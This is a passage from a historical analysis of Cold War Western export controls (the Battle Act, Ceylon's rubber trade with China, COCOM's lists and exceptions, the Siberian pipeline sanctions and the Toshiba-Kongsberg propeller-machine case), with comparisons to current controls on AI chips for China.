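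Their superiors seem to have accepted the central recommendation, because the Foreign Operations Administration told Congress the following year that no aid recipient had knowingly permitted any shipment of atomic materials. Congress could take away the president's power to waive the penalty, but executive branch officials still had to decide what a foreign government had known. A modern law that punished governments for knowingly letting AI chips reach China would leave officials the same discretion.

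### The country that did lose its aid

Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was China's main source of rubber. It was not a member of the United Nations and had not joined the UN embargo on strategic goods for China. In September 1951 an American envoy told the Ceylonese government that it could have no exception under the Kem Amendment while its rubber went to China. The Ceylonese replied that American pressure might drive the country "into the other camp", according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian (1951).

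The United States ended Ceylon's economic aid that October, shortly before the Battle Act replaced the Kem Amendment, and did not resume it under the new law. It also refused to license exports of sulphur, which Ceylon needed to protect its rubber trees. Neither measure stopped Ceylon from selling rubber to China. Lyon (1952) reports in a Commerce Department memorandum, *Expansion of Program Determination 810*, that the whole Soviet bloc had previously taken less than 1 percent of Ceylon's rubber exports. China alone took 20.2 percent between September 1951 and June 1952, and 38.7 percent in August 1952.

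China was paying about 37 percent more than the Singapore price. Time reported in 1952 that China had offered 33 cents a pound and that the cancelled aid was worth $500,000. At 33 cents a pound, 50,000 tons a year would earn Ceylon about $37 million. If the premium stayed at 37 percent, it would account for about $10 million of that, or 20 times the aid.

American allies also undercut the sulphur ban. Britain shipped 500 tons although it knew Washington objected. France then issued its own licences, citing the British ones, and Italy licensed 2,000 tons before agreeing to hold back half for a while. Most of this sulphur had probably come from the United States originally. Lyon believed that Ceylon had been close to restricting its rubber exports when the British sulphur arrived. That may be right, although Lyon's office was responsible for the policy and had a reason to think it was working.

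Four years later, Washington again offered Ceylon aid, about $5 million, on much easier terms. The notes to *Telegram From the Embassy in Ceylon to the Department of State* (Crowe, 1956) show that Washington decided to give the aid on 11 January 1956, and only on 19 January asked its ambassador to explore how Ceylon could regulate its trade with China so as to qualify. In return, Ceylon would embargo other strategic goods and limit its rubber sales to China to 50,000 tons a year, the amount its contract with China already required. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Ceylon* (Office of the Historian, 1956) shows that Washington planned to announce that Ceylon was cooperating under the Battle Act.

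The contrast with the seven COCOM members is not very surprising, because Ceylon had no American bases, no place in NATO's plans and little aid to lose. Cutting off its aid therefore did little harm to American interests. It achieved little because it did not hurt Ceylon much either.

### Smaller rewards and penalties

American officials recognised early that the Battle Act's penalty was too large. In September 1952 a working group in the defence secretary's office warned that applying it to a major recipient would almost inevitably damage that country's contribution to the common defence. The group's paper, the CIA's *Report and Recommendation on Measures Short of Terminating Aid* (1952), proposed smaller measures, such as directing military purchases towards cooperative firms and refusing individual export licences. The group expected these to work better as rewards than as punishments.

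Agencies were already using some of these measures, but without coordinating them. The countries affected did not always know what Washington wanted, which made threats less likely to change their behaviour. The group could not isolate the measures' effects but suspected they were slight.

A staff study of May 1955, filed with the same paper, gives more examples. The United States held up licences for excavating machinery bound for Britain after Britain withdrew its assurances that such machinery would not go on to the Soviet bloc, and resumed licensing when Britain renewed them. The penalty was small, closely connected to the problem, and easy to remove once Britain complied. The study's only example of curtailed aid was Ceylon.

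The study also describes pressure on companies, such as when the United States denied licences and military contracts to the trading firm Wheelock Marden, which then opened negotiations about its China business. This kind of pressure avoided a confrontation with the firm's government, and it is closer to how American export rules work today than the Battle Act is.

### Korea and the longer list for China

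America's allies were more willing to restrict trade with China than with the Soviet Union, because several of them were fighting China in Korea. On 18 May 1951 the UN General Assembly called on member states to deny China goods that would strengthen its forces in Korea. In January 1953 the British colonial secretary was asked in Parliament when Malaya, then under British rule, could sell rubber to China again. He answered that lifting the ban would break Britain's obligation under the UN resolution, and did not mention American aid (Hansard, 1953).

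Britain meanwhile let practically unlimited quantities of rubber go to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, even though, as Lyon complained, it could be sent on to China. Similarly, of the $15 million in embargoed goods that aid recipients knowingly let through in 1952 and 1953, only $98 worth went to China.

In 1952 the COCOM governments set up a sister committee, ChinCom, to coordinate the controls on China. The China list included roughly 200 items that members could still sell to the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. The United States went further and banned all its exports to China and North Korea.

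The allies continued to trade with China in goods that were not on the list. According to the Foreign Operations Administration, non-communist countries exported $270 million of goods to China in 1953, slightly more than the year before. West German sales rose from $2.8 million to $25 million. The agency acknowledged that allied policies differed from the American one but ruled out coercing the allies to change them.

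It supported this with two statements from December 1953. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles declared that helping other countries did not give the United States the right "to dictate their trade policies", and Eisenhower endorsed this the next day. An ally estimating how likely it was to be punished could have read both statements in the government's own report on the law that threatened the punishment.

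### The allies shorten the lists

Stalin died in March 1953, and the fighting in Korea stopped in July. The danger seemed to be receding, so Western European governments wanted to sell more to the East. In February 1954, Winston Churchill publicly called for substantially looser controls.

The Eisenhower administration was already reviewing its own trade-control lists and had decided to give great weight to its allies' economic and political problems and to concentrate on enforcing the controls that remained. In January 1954, a presidential commission recommended that Washington stop objecting to more trade in peaceful goods between Western Europe and the European Soviet bloc.

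Part of the difficulty was deciding which goods were peaceful. The Foreign Operations Administration defined strategic goods as those that would contribute significantly to the Soviet bloc's "warmaking power", but conceded that two equally competent experts might disagree about a particular item. Even bicycles and typewriters helped the Soviet economy a little. If Washington had treated every such disagreement as a breach, it would have threatened to stop an ally's aid over a difference of technical opinion.

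In August 1954 COCOM cut its lists for the Soviet bloc by nearly half. The United States wanted a smaller cut but accepted this one. Allies could then sell many more goods without needing a waiver. A fall in violations after 1954 would therefore be weak evidence that the threat to cut off aid had become more effective.

The governments left the China list as it was, which widened the gap between it and the Soviet list. British ministers saw little point in refusing to sell China goods it could get through the Soviet Union. In December 1955 the National Security Council discussed a British decision to reduce the China controls unilaterally, according to another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian.

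The United States agreed to some easing of controls on trade with China in April 1957 after pressure from Britain and Japan, according to *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The British government did not think the American terms went far enough. On 23 May, the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Trade with China* (1957) that Britain considered the differential "farcical" and might act alone. Its correspondent expected the other 13 members of the committee to side with Britain against the United States.

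A week later, Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union. Most of the other members, including West Germany and Japan, followed within months. The United States kept its own total embargo but did not punish Britain or the others.

Washington had the means to hurt Britain. Six months earlier, during the Suez crisis, it had used Britain's need for financial support to force a withdrawal from Egypt. It was willing to coerce a close ally to stop a war, but not to stop sales of machinery and trucks to China. The threat was weak partly because Eisenhower, who would have had to carry it out, privately doubted that the stricter China controls made sense.

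### Whether aid bought compliance

The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the United States used the threat of losing aid to push reluctant Europeans into a broad embargo. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) attributes much less to that threat and more to the Korean War. Ian Jackson's *The Economic Cold War* (2001) also questions the coercion account and emphasises how much Britain shaped the controls.

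The waivers alone aren't enough to judge whether the threat of losing aid worked. An ally that cancelled a sale because of the threat needed no waiver, so the list of waivers includes only the threat's failures. The best evidence of a success is in Truman's letter of December 1952. At Washington's request, Western European governments froze and reviewed their remaining deliveries under old contracts, then cancelled about a quarter and kept the rest. They would probably not have done this unprompted, but they cancelled only the deliveries they thought they could drop without dishonouring clear commitments.

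The small volume of forbidden trade does not prove that the law worked. Truman noted that Britain had introduced export controls before the United States did. Western European governments did not need the threat of losing aid to see why they should not sell arms to the Soviet Union, and none of the shipments for which Washington waived the aid cutoff were arms.

The disputes of 1954 and 1957 are more informative, because in both the allies clearly wanted something different from Washington. They got much of what they wanted by negotiation in 1954, and Britain went ahead without American agreement in 1957. COCOM also outlasted American economic aid to Western Europe, which had largely ended by the 1960s. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, COCOM worked reasonably well in that decade, when members had settled on a narrow list of militarily significant goods. If the threat of losing aid had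 kept the allies compliant, compliance should have worsened once the aid ended.

The second reading therefore fits the evidence better. Allies mostly complied with the controls they agreed with, and Washington waived or negotiated away the rest. The aid may still have helped. In 1951 Italy still got about an eighth of its imported coal and more than a tenth of its imported wheat from the Soviet bloc, and Britain bought large amounts of grain and timber from it. Buying these goods elsewhere would have taken dollars that neither country had. Truman argued that American aid had helped Western Europe reduce its dependence on the East, and that withdrawing it would increase the flow of strategic goods to the bloc.

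On this account, aid encouraged countries to comply mainly by making compliance affordable. The 1955 staff study similarly ranked inducements that gave a country another market for its restricted goods as the most effective. Ceylon had asked for such a market. Early in 1952 it was negotiating to sell its rubber to the United States, and Lyon thought the talks were going well until the prime minister died that March.

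A security guarantee is less useful than aid for replacing lost trade. Aid could pay for Canadian grain or buy rubber that would otherwise have gone to China, but a promise to defend the Netherlands does not replace ASML's Chinese customers.

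## COCOM's lists and exemptions

COCOM's exceptions let members make some sales that the controls would otherwise have blocked. By the mid-1970s, members were requesting more than a thousand exceptions a year, and COCOM refused very few.

### How items reached the lists

Members seldom argued about the munitions and atomic energy lists. Most disputes concerned industrial goods, because these were dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) gives three grounds for listing them. An item could be listed if it was specially designed or mainly used for making or operating weapons, if it contained unique know-how that would give the target's arms industry significant direct help, or if the target had a shortage of it that held back weapons production and was unlikely to end soon. An item listed on the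 last ground could be removed because Soviet factories had learned to make it, even if it was still just as useful to an army.

The industrial list had three parts, which the Office of Technology Assessment describes in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. Members agreed not to sell goods on International List I without an exception. They could sell goods on List II up to a set value or number of units. They could sell goods on List III if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to COCOM.

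Until 1985, members reviewed the lists every three or four years. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit proposals at least four months in advance, and other members could reply with counterproposals. Two rounds of negotiation followed, and a revised list took effect 60 days after every member had accepted it. American technical groups prepared by asking who else made each item, what the Soviet Union could use instead, and whether Soviet engineers could copy it by taking one apart. From 1985, members reviewed a quarter of the list every year to keep up with new technology.

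COCOM members had to agree unanimously to remove items from the lists as well as to add them. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the same 1987 study, defends this rule for additions but criticises it for removals. A single government could keep an item under control after all the others had stopped believing in the restriction, and those others might then enforce it half-heartedly. The panel suggested letting members remove items without a unanimous vote and adding a sunset clause, under which some items would drop off the list unless members agreed to renew them.

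### Asking for an exception

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to, say, a Soviet oil ministry first applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it sent the request to Paris. The other members then considered how advanced the item was, what the buyer wanted it for, whether they could trust the buyer, and whether similar goods were available outside COCOM. They often disagreed, and in the 1980s they still had no computerised file of past decisions.

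In Washington, officials from five departments reviewed each request with advice from the CIA and passed disagreements to their superiors. COCOM's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with a two-week extension and then further weeks if the applicant agreed. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American export-control officials did not know the deadlines existed.

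Smaller governments often lacked engineers who could assess an application, so they asked local companies for advice. Officials removed confidential details first, but exporters still suspected that rivals were learning about their deals.

Only the most advanced goods needed a full vote. By the mid-1980s COCOM had five levels of control, as the National Academies explain.

| Level | What the exporting government had to do |
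|---|---|
| General embargo | Obtain every member's approval for an exception |
| Favourable consideration | Submit each sale, which the others would treat favourably if it met conditions in the list's notes |
| 45-day procedure | Submit a product once, after which later sales faced lighter rules or none |
| Notification | Tell COCOM 30 days before shipment, without needing its approval |
| National discretion | Decide alone and report statistics every month |

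A government could also override a refusal by declaring that the sale was in its national interest. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments did not submit awkward cases to the committee, as when Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### How often members asked and refused

COCOM published neither its lists nor its decisions, so the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from national lists and private interviews. By their count, it fell from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, grew to 161 by August 1965, and was down to 149 in March 1976. The figures are rough because one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of them.

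The embargo of the 1960s was much narrower than the Korean War embargo, and the exceptions to it were small. Members approved sales worth $11 million as exceptions in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, a rise far greater than inflation can explain. During détente, the easing of East-West tension in the 1970s, members relaxed the embargo mainly through exceptions and left the length of the list almost unchanged.

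*Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the number of exceptions in this period in the thousands each year, but the figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* imply fewer, with about 500 approvals a year from 1971 to 1973 and roughly 840 to 1,650 a year from 1974 to 1978. The most complete counts cover four years.

| Year | Requests | Of which American | Approved | Refused | Refused, as a share of allied requests |
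|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 6.0% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 4.6% |

(The remaining requests were withdrawn or still pending.)

The American share was between 39 and 44 percent, somewhat less than the "approximately half" that the Office of Technology Assessment gives in its text. This was still surprisingly large for the country with the strictest national controls. American firms led the world in computers and often had no competitor, so they had more occasions to request exemptions.

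None of the refused requests came from the United States. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed. This was a serious weakness in COCOM, because the United States examined requests most strictly but was also one of the biggest applicants. When an American firm wanted an exception, the government most likely to object was therefore the one making the request.

Counting refusals probably understates how much the allies gave up. In 1976 they withdrew 29 requests worth $186 million, about twice the value of the allied sales that COCOM approved that year. A government that expected an American veto had good reason to withdraw quietly, though some of these deals may have collapsed for commercial reasons, and a few large projects could account for most of the total. Withdrawals came to only $9 million the next year, so 1976 may have been unusual.

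After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other COCOM members to stop granting Soviet buyers exceptions to the general embargo. The policy was still in force when the National Academies published their study in 1987. It did not cover Eastern Europe, nor did it affect goods at the lower levels of control, which did not need an exception.

China got easier terms. At the end of 1985, COCOM members agreed to let one another sell it certain equipment in 27 categories at national discretion. West German officials had warned in 1979 that favouring China in this way might make COCOM disintegrate, but COCOM lasted until 1994.

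### Computers under COCOM

Computers are the closest Cold War parallel to today's AI chips. The same machine could forecast the weather or help design a warhead, so members could not tell from the hardware alone whether a sale was safe. From 1973 to 1977, computers made up 50 to 66 percent of approved exceptions by value.

One solution was to control computers by their processing data rate, a measure of how many bits a machine could handle per second. In March 1974, President Nixon's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* raised the American limit for simplified exports from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials were to review anything faster case by case and allow it only for "demonstrably peaceful applications". Nixon kept the restrictions on computer factories and design know-how.

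By the mid-1980s COCOM sorted computers into several performance bands. According to the press report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a computer rated at 48 million or above needed a general exception. Those rated between 28 and 48 million went through a 30-day review, in which members would look favourably on the sale if the buyer seemed suitable.

The threshold for a full review was therefore only 50 percent higher than the American threshold of 1974. Over the same decade, the number of transistors on a leading chip had doubled about every two years. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary machines as technology improves, and COCOM could raise one only if every member agreed.

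COCOM's controls extended to personal computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its partners to tighten controls even on models in common commercial use. The Defense Department wanted to keep the restrictions in the 1980s although, as *The Economist* observed, the machines "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". Members argued for ten years about which computers to deny to the Soviet military before agreeing, in the list review that ended in 1985, to stop controlling the less powerful ones.

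#### Selling with safeguards

When COCOM members granted an exception for a faster computer, they could set conditions on how the buyer used it. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) traces one such sale. In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer company, and a French oil-survey firm agreed to sell China a system based on the Cyber 172 for $6.7 million. China wanted it to analyse seismic data in its search for offshore oil. Because the technology was American, the sale needed a licence from Washington as well as COCOM's approval.

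American officials had just rejected a comparable machine, the Burroughs B-7700, which had many uses and would have needed strict inspections that China would not accept. The Cyber had a narrower purpose, but in March 1976 the Commerce Department still demanded that its official use be limited for at least three years after installation. Control Data proposed a less strict arrangement, in which a technician would stay on site for 18 months and could return for visits. China agreed but did not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

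The United States dropped its objection in October 1976, and Control Data delivered the machine in September 1979, five years after the contract. The safeguard made it harder to move the computer to a weapons laboratory, but no one without free access to it could be sure what it was calculating. Some European businessmen also doubted the value of buyers' written assurances. An American official conceded that the assurances might have limited effect but said "it makes us feel good" to receive them.

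Members also used the procedure to fight over business. In July 1978 the United States asked COCOM to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 to a Chinese factory. The Japanese delegate objected that the request should have come from Japan, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the computer and its main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany agreed with Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one for the same computer, and COCOM approved it, apparently without any member changing its view of the military risk.

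American exporters disliked the process too. The head of Control Data complained that the Defense Department's "inconsistent" reviews were creating an "adversarial" relationship with industry (Phenomenal World, 2021).

### From machines to know-how

The best-known exception that Americans came to regret involved ball bearings. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision bearings, which have many civilian uses but also go into the gyroscopes that guide missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that the machines likely helped the Soviet Union improve its ballistic missile guidance. How much they helped is harder to establish, since Soviet engineers were also working on the problem in other ways.

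The Bucy Report of 1976, written by a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, defined technology as the "specific know-how" required to design and manufacture a product. On this view, teaching a Soviet factory to produce computers was more dangerous than selling it a few. Similarly, a machine that makes bearings can supply a factory for years, long after a shipment of bearings would run out.

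The Defense Department responded with a list of militarily critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. Controlling know-how could have let Washington release many finished products, but in practice it extended the controls, because the same know-how often served civilian and military production. The Bucy Report even favoured controlling computers for ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that they increased the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

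Other COCOM members were sceptical. They told the Office of Technology Assessment that their governments had no legal authority to control the sale of know-how, and that nobody could separate a technology from the product that embodied it. They moved some way towards the American position in 1985, when their ministers endorsed work on controlling exports of intangible know-how.

### Why the lists were hard to keep short

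Deciding which goods were strategic remained difficult after the 1950s. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies study, notes that someone could argue for restricting even subsidised grain, because the Soviet Union would spend the savings on weapons. The panel preferred to control only technologies that members could easily identify with military uses.

During détente, the allies approved equipment for a large Soviet truck factory on the Kama River. Some of its trucks later carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan, and machinery that had seemed harmless then looked like military aid.

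Washington also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct that had little to do with the goods. In July 1978, around the time of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky's trial, President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. Carter reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. West German officials found the episode bewildering, and even French officials criticised Carter's refusal.

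Congress also pushed officials towards refusing exports. Members who opposed détente publicised cases in which Western goods had helped the Soviet military. Officials who approved a harmful export might have to explain it at a hearing, but refusing a harmless one usually only disappointed a company. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the resulting attitude as "better safe than sorry".

These pressures were strongest in the United States, and COCOM's unanimity rule limited their effect. Cupitt and McIntyre's figures show no steady growth from 1958 to 1976. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed banning the sale of ready-to-run factories worth more than $100 million. After Poland's government imposed martial law, the United States proposed adding oil and gas equipment. The allies usually resisted these proposals. But in the list review that ended in 1985, they agreed to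 add robotics, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, superalloys and certain machine tools, which had a clearer military use. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US Tech Export Controls on China* finds the same pattern across COCOM's history.

When Washington could not persuade COCOM to restrict an item, it sometimes tried other channels. In November 1962 it wanted to stop allies from selling large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. It knew Britain would block this in COCOM, so it used NATO instead. The West German government made several companies cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain, Italy and Japan continued to sell pipe.

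The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the difference to America's greater political leverage over West Germany. That leverage probably owed a lot to American protection, since West Germany was on the front line and could not have defended West Berlin alone. This is better evidence for linkage than the aid laws, but it also shows linkage's limits. The other sellers kept selling, the pipeline was still finished, about a year late, and the Soviet Union sped up the development of its own pipe industry.

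### Whether exemptions held COCOM together

Exemptions may have kept allies in COCOM by letting them make sales they would otherwise have resented losing. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, Britain wanted to sell computers in the East in the 1970s, and the United States let it export its slower models, while strictly controlling the faster ones, to keep it engaged in the committee. In the model used earlier, exemptions lower *g*, the profit from breaking the rules, because the ally can make part of that profit legally. Waivers for South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with factories in China work in much the same way.

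The large number of exemption requests in the 1970s is weak evidence of cheating, because a government that submits a request is still following the procedure, and one that intends to ignore the rules has no need to apply. Critics nonetheless think exemptions taught members that the rules did not matter. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some ignored COCOM altogether.

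The freeze on Soviet exceptions after 1979 is a rough test of whether members stayed in COCOM mainly for the exceptions. No member left, and Spain and Australia later joined. However, the invasion of Afghanistan had also made the allies more worried about the Soviet Union, and they could still sell to Eastern Europe and China. The freeze therefore shows that members could do without exceptions for one target at a time of high tension, but not whether COCOM would have survived the 1970s without them.

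There is better evidence that the long lists did harm. Officials in Europe and Asia told a National Academies panel that COCOM was trying to control more than it could enforce, and the panel concluded that this encouraged laxness. French officials later excused an unauthorised sale of milling machines partly by claiming that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits. That excuse is more persuasive when many of the limits look arbitrary.

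Members' use of exceptions also did some damage. French officials suspected their partners of blocking sales until the partners' own firms could offer the same product. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used exceptions to gain an unfair commercial advantage and found none. But U.S. allies could see that Washington requested more exceptions than any other member and objected to their requests while its own were approved. COCOM allies at least had a vote on American exceptions, while today's allies have no vote on the waivers Washington grants.

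## Violations and the punishment of allies in the 1980s

COCOM could not punish a member that broke its rules, and for decades the United States seldom tried to do so itself. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, argues that Washington overlooked allied evasions because it feared that pressure might destroy the committee. In 1976, for example, the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused, then relented because similar presses were available from France, and asked COCOM for an exception. French firms had exported such presses without asking the committee. COCOM still refused the American request because France would not admit to the sales, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

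Washington was much less forgiving in two disputes of the 1980s. The first was about a gas pipeline that the allies had never agreed to obstruct. In the second, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm secretly broke rules that their governments accepted.

### The Siberian pipeline

At the start of the 1980s the Soviet Union was planning a 5,700-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and West European companies had contracts to equip it. President Reagan raised objections with West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in April 1981, and with Schmidt and French President François Mitterrand that July. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the main American argument was that major NATO allies would come to depend on Soviet gas, and that Moscow could threaten to cut it off in a crisis. The Europeans went ahead, which COCOM's rules allowed because pipeline equipment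 was not under embargo.

Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981, which gave the pipeline's opponents in Washington a new argument against it. In three days of meetings before Christmas, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the UN ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, wanted to cripple the pipeline's construction. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted limited sanctions, according to a note from the Office of the Historian. On 30 December the United States banned American exports of equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas. It already restricted equipment for finding and producing them.

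European firms were using General Electric licences to build turbines for the compressors that push gas through the pipeline. Only one of these firms, Alsthom of France, could also make the rotors, the turbines' spinning parts, so the American ban stopped General Electric's rotors but not Alsthom's.

In February 1982 the State Department opposed closing this gap by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees. One reason, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), was that the United States was still trying to get its allies to adopt similar measures. The allies still had not adopted them after a summit at Versailles in June. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to American companies' subsidiaries abroad and to foreign companies using American designs. This meant that a French company could not put a French-made rotor into a turbine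 for a Soviet customer.

Most of the governments affected said they would not comply. The contracts mattered greatly to some firms. AEG-Telefunken, the West German parent of the turbine maker AEG-Kanis, was in financial trouble and might have gone bankrupt without a $265 million order, according to another report by the Congressional Research Service (1982). Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister thought the policy might come to mark "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes both.

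France and Britain then ordered their companies to deliver. In September a Soviet freighter docked at Glasgow to collect six turbines from John Brown Engineering, the first of 21 on order, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. John Brown used some American parts and had several subsidiaries in the United States, so obeying either government would put it in trouble with the other.

The United States responded with denial orders, which cut a company off from American exports. The Commerce Department's orders, collected as *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982), covered firms in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain. But Washington soon narrowed the penalties, a day after the State Department had insisted there would be no backtracking, according to another report in Papers Past. An American official explained that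 a full order could destroy the firm John Brown, "and the British are good allies".

A protector evidently has trouble carrying out even threats much milder than abandoning an ally. Here Washington hesitated to ruin one engineering company, and it had plenty of other reasons to want the dispute over. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Summary and Conclusions*, dated 17 September 1982, said the alliance was in its "most severe crisis" for many years, although it traced the beginnings to quarrels under President Carter. Members of the House of Representatives were trying to overturn the sanctions, an effort that The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote* called a serious challenge to Reagan's foreign policy.

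### The American retreat

George Shultz, who replaced Haig that summer, negotiated a way out of the sanctions by drafting an agreement with the allies on trade with the East. On 9 November, Reagan's advisers discussed whether the agreement was worth more than the sanctions. Minutes of the National Security Council (1982) show that they disagreed about what they had gained.

Under the draft, governments would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they carried out studies. They would also strengthen COCOM, try to harmonise their export credits and examine whether to control some oil and gas technology. Weinberger said that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, the draft was "basically an agreement to consider an agreement". He wanted to suspend the June measures and keep the December ones until the studies produced firm commitments.

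Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige could not see how this would help. Keeping the December ban would leave American companies under controls while European ones took their business, which would put little pressure on European governments. He also thought the sanctions were then at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. Shultz expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline eventually and did not want American sanctions still in force when it did, because they would look like a failure.

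Reagan announced on 13 November that he was lifting both the December and the June measures. In Hansard's *Soviet Pipeline Sanctions*, Thatcher welcomed their removal "in their entirety" and mentioned the relief for John Brown's workforce.

The Europeans had kept their contracts and their pipeline, but this led to layoffs in Britain, a few months of penalties on their companies, and the pause in new gas contracts. Several governments also asked for side letters confirming that deals already in progress would not count as new ones.

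The United States got the pause and the studies, and Shultz thought the sanctions had drawn the world's attention to Poland. The sanctions also delayed the pipeline, though the intelligence agencies disagreed about by how much. But American manufacturers lost Soviet orders, and Baldrige feared that Alsthom would take over General Electric's rotor business. The promised improvements to COCOM were hardly a concession, since they were already under way. According to the National Academies, the committee had held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years that January, months before Reagan extended the ban.

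The allies made only small concessions, and it took an open quarrel with four major allies to get them. Weinberger believed that the allies would have made none if the sanctions had not hurt them, and he may have been right.

Shultz's handling of the agreement is more useful for thinking about linkage. He told the meeting that the allies had been careful not to discuss the sanctions during the talks, so that they could feel they weren't negotiating under duress. He also acknowledged that their final approval depended on what Reagan did about the sanctions. Everyone in the room knew that the agreement and the sanctions were linked, but Shultz suggested announcing that Reagan had acted "in the light of this agreement" and not because of it. A written condition like the one in the Battle Act would have ruled out this tact.

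### Machines for quieter submarines

A submarine's propeller makes noise mainly because its blades cause pressure changes in the water and cut through the wake left by fins and other parts of the hull. Better-shaped blades are quieter, but cutting them from metal takes a very precise machine. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a spy ring led by John Walker, who retired from the US Navy in 1976, was passing secrets to Moscow. Soviet officials learned from the ring how easily the US Navy could follow their submarines by sound, and they looked to the West for machine tools that could make quieter propellers.

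In early 1980, a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine made a propeller-milling machine called the MBP-110, which had nine independently controlled axes of movement and cost $4 million to $5 million. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the computers that would guide it.

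According to Wrubel, the companies signed five contracts in 1981. One covered four milling machines, with spare parts and service for five years, sold through the large trading house C. Itoh. Two covered Kongsberg's computers, some of which went to Toshiba Machine for installation before shipment. The last two were for Wako Koeki's finder's fee.

To get export licences, the sellers declared that the machines had only two axes, which would have put them within COCOM's limits, and were for a civilian plant in Leningrad. At least some went to a naval shipyard nearby. The licence application named a model that did not appear in Toshiba Machine's brochures, but no Japanese official queried it or noticed that a different machine had left the country.

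The sellers shipped the machines directly to the Soviet Union rather than through a third country. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect them, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install them. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four more milling machines, this time with five axes.

A shortage of staff partly explains the violations. Japan had 34 inspectors for COCOM's rules and Norway had six licensing officials, while the American licensing office alone had 488. Some Japanese officials may also have helped companies evade the rules. A Japanese newspaper reported that a member of the trade ministry's staff had written Toshiba Machine a memo describing ways around them.

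#### The French sales

Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of COCOM's rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that Toshiba's own investigation, published in September 1987, named the French firm Forest Line as possibly the first seller.

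Toshiba had an obvious reason to say this, because it was fighting to keep $2.3 billion of American business. But French officials did not deny the sales. They claimed that the machines were only slightly over the limit, that détente had been "in vogue" at the time, and that COCOM "did not work very well".

Washington regularly overlooked French evasions, which may have kept France in the committee but also helped bring Toshiba Machine into the market. This is the clearest case in COCOM's history of one unpunished breach leading to another. It fits the model used earlier, in which a firm or government that sees others selling gains less by holding back, because its restraint no longer keeps the technology from the target.

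#### How the sale came out

Nobody in Western intelligence seems to have noticed the shipments until 1985, and accounts differ on how they came to light. Japanese officials said the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened that December to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. When nobody did, he allegedly wrote to COCOM. Pentagon officials said they had deduced the sale from a series of clues. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a third version, in which American analysts discovered advanced propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987 and an investigation led back to the two companies.

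An American newspaper published the story on 27 April 1987. If the Japanese account is right, a failed blackmail attempt exposed the case, and COCOM's own procedures played no part.

#### How much harm it did

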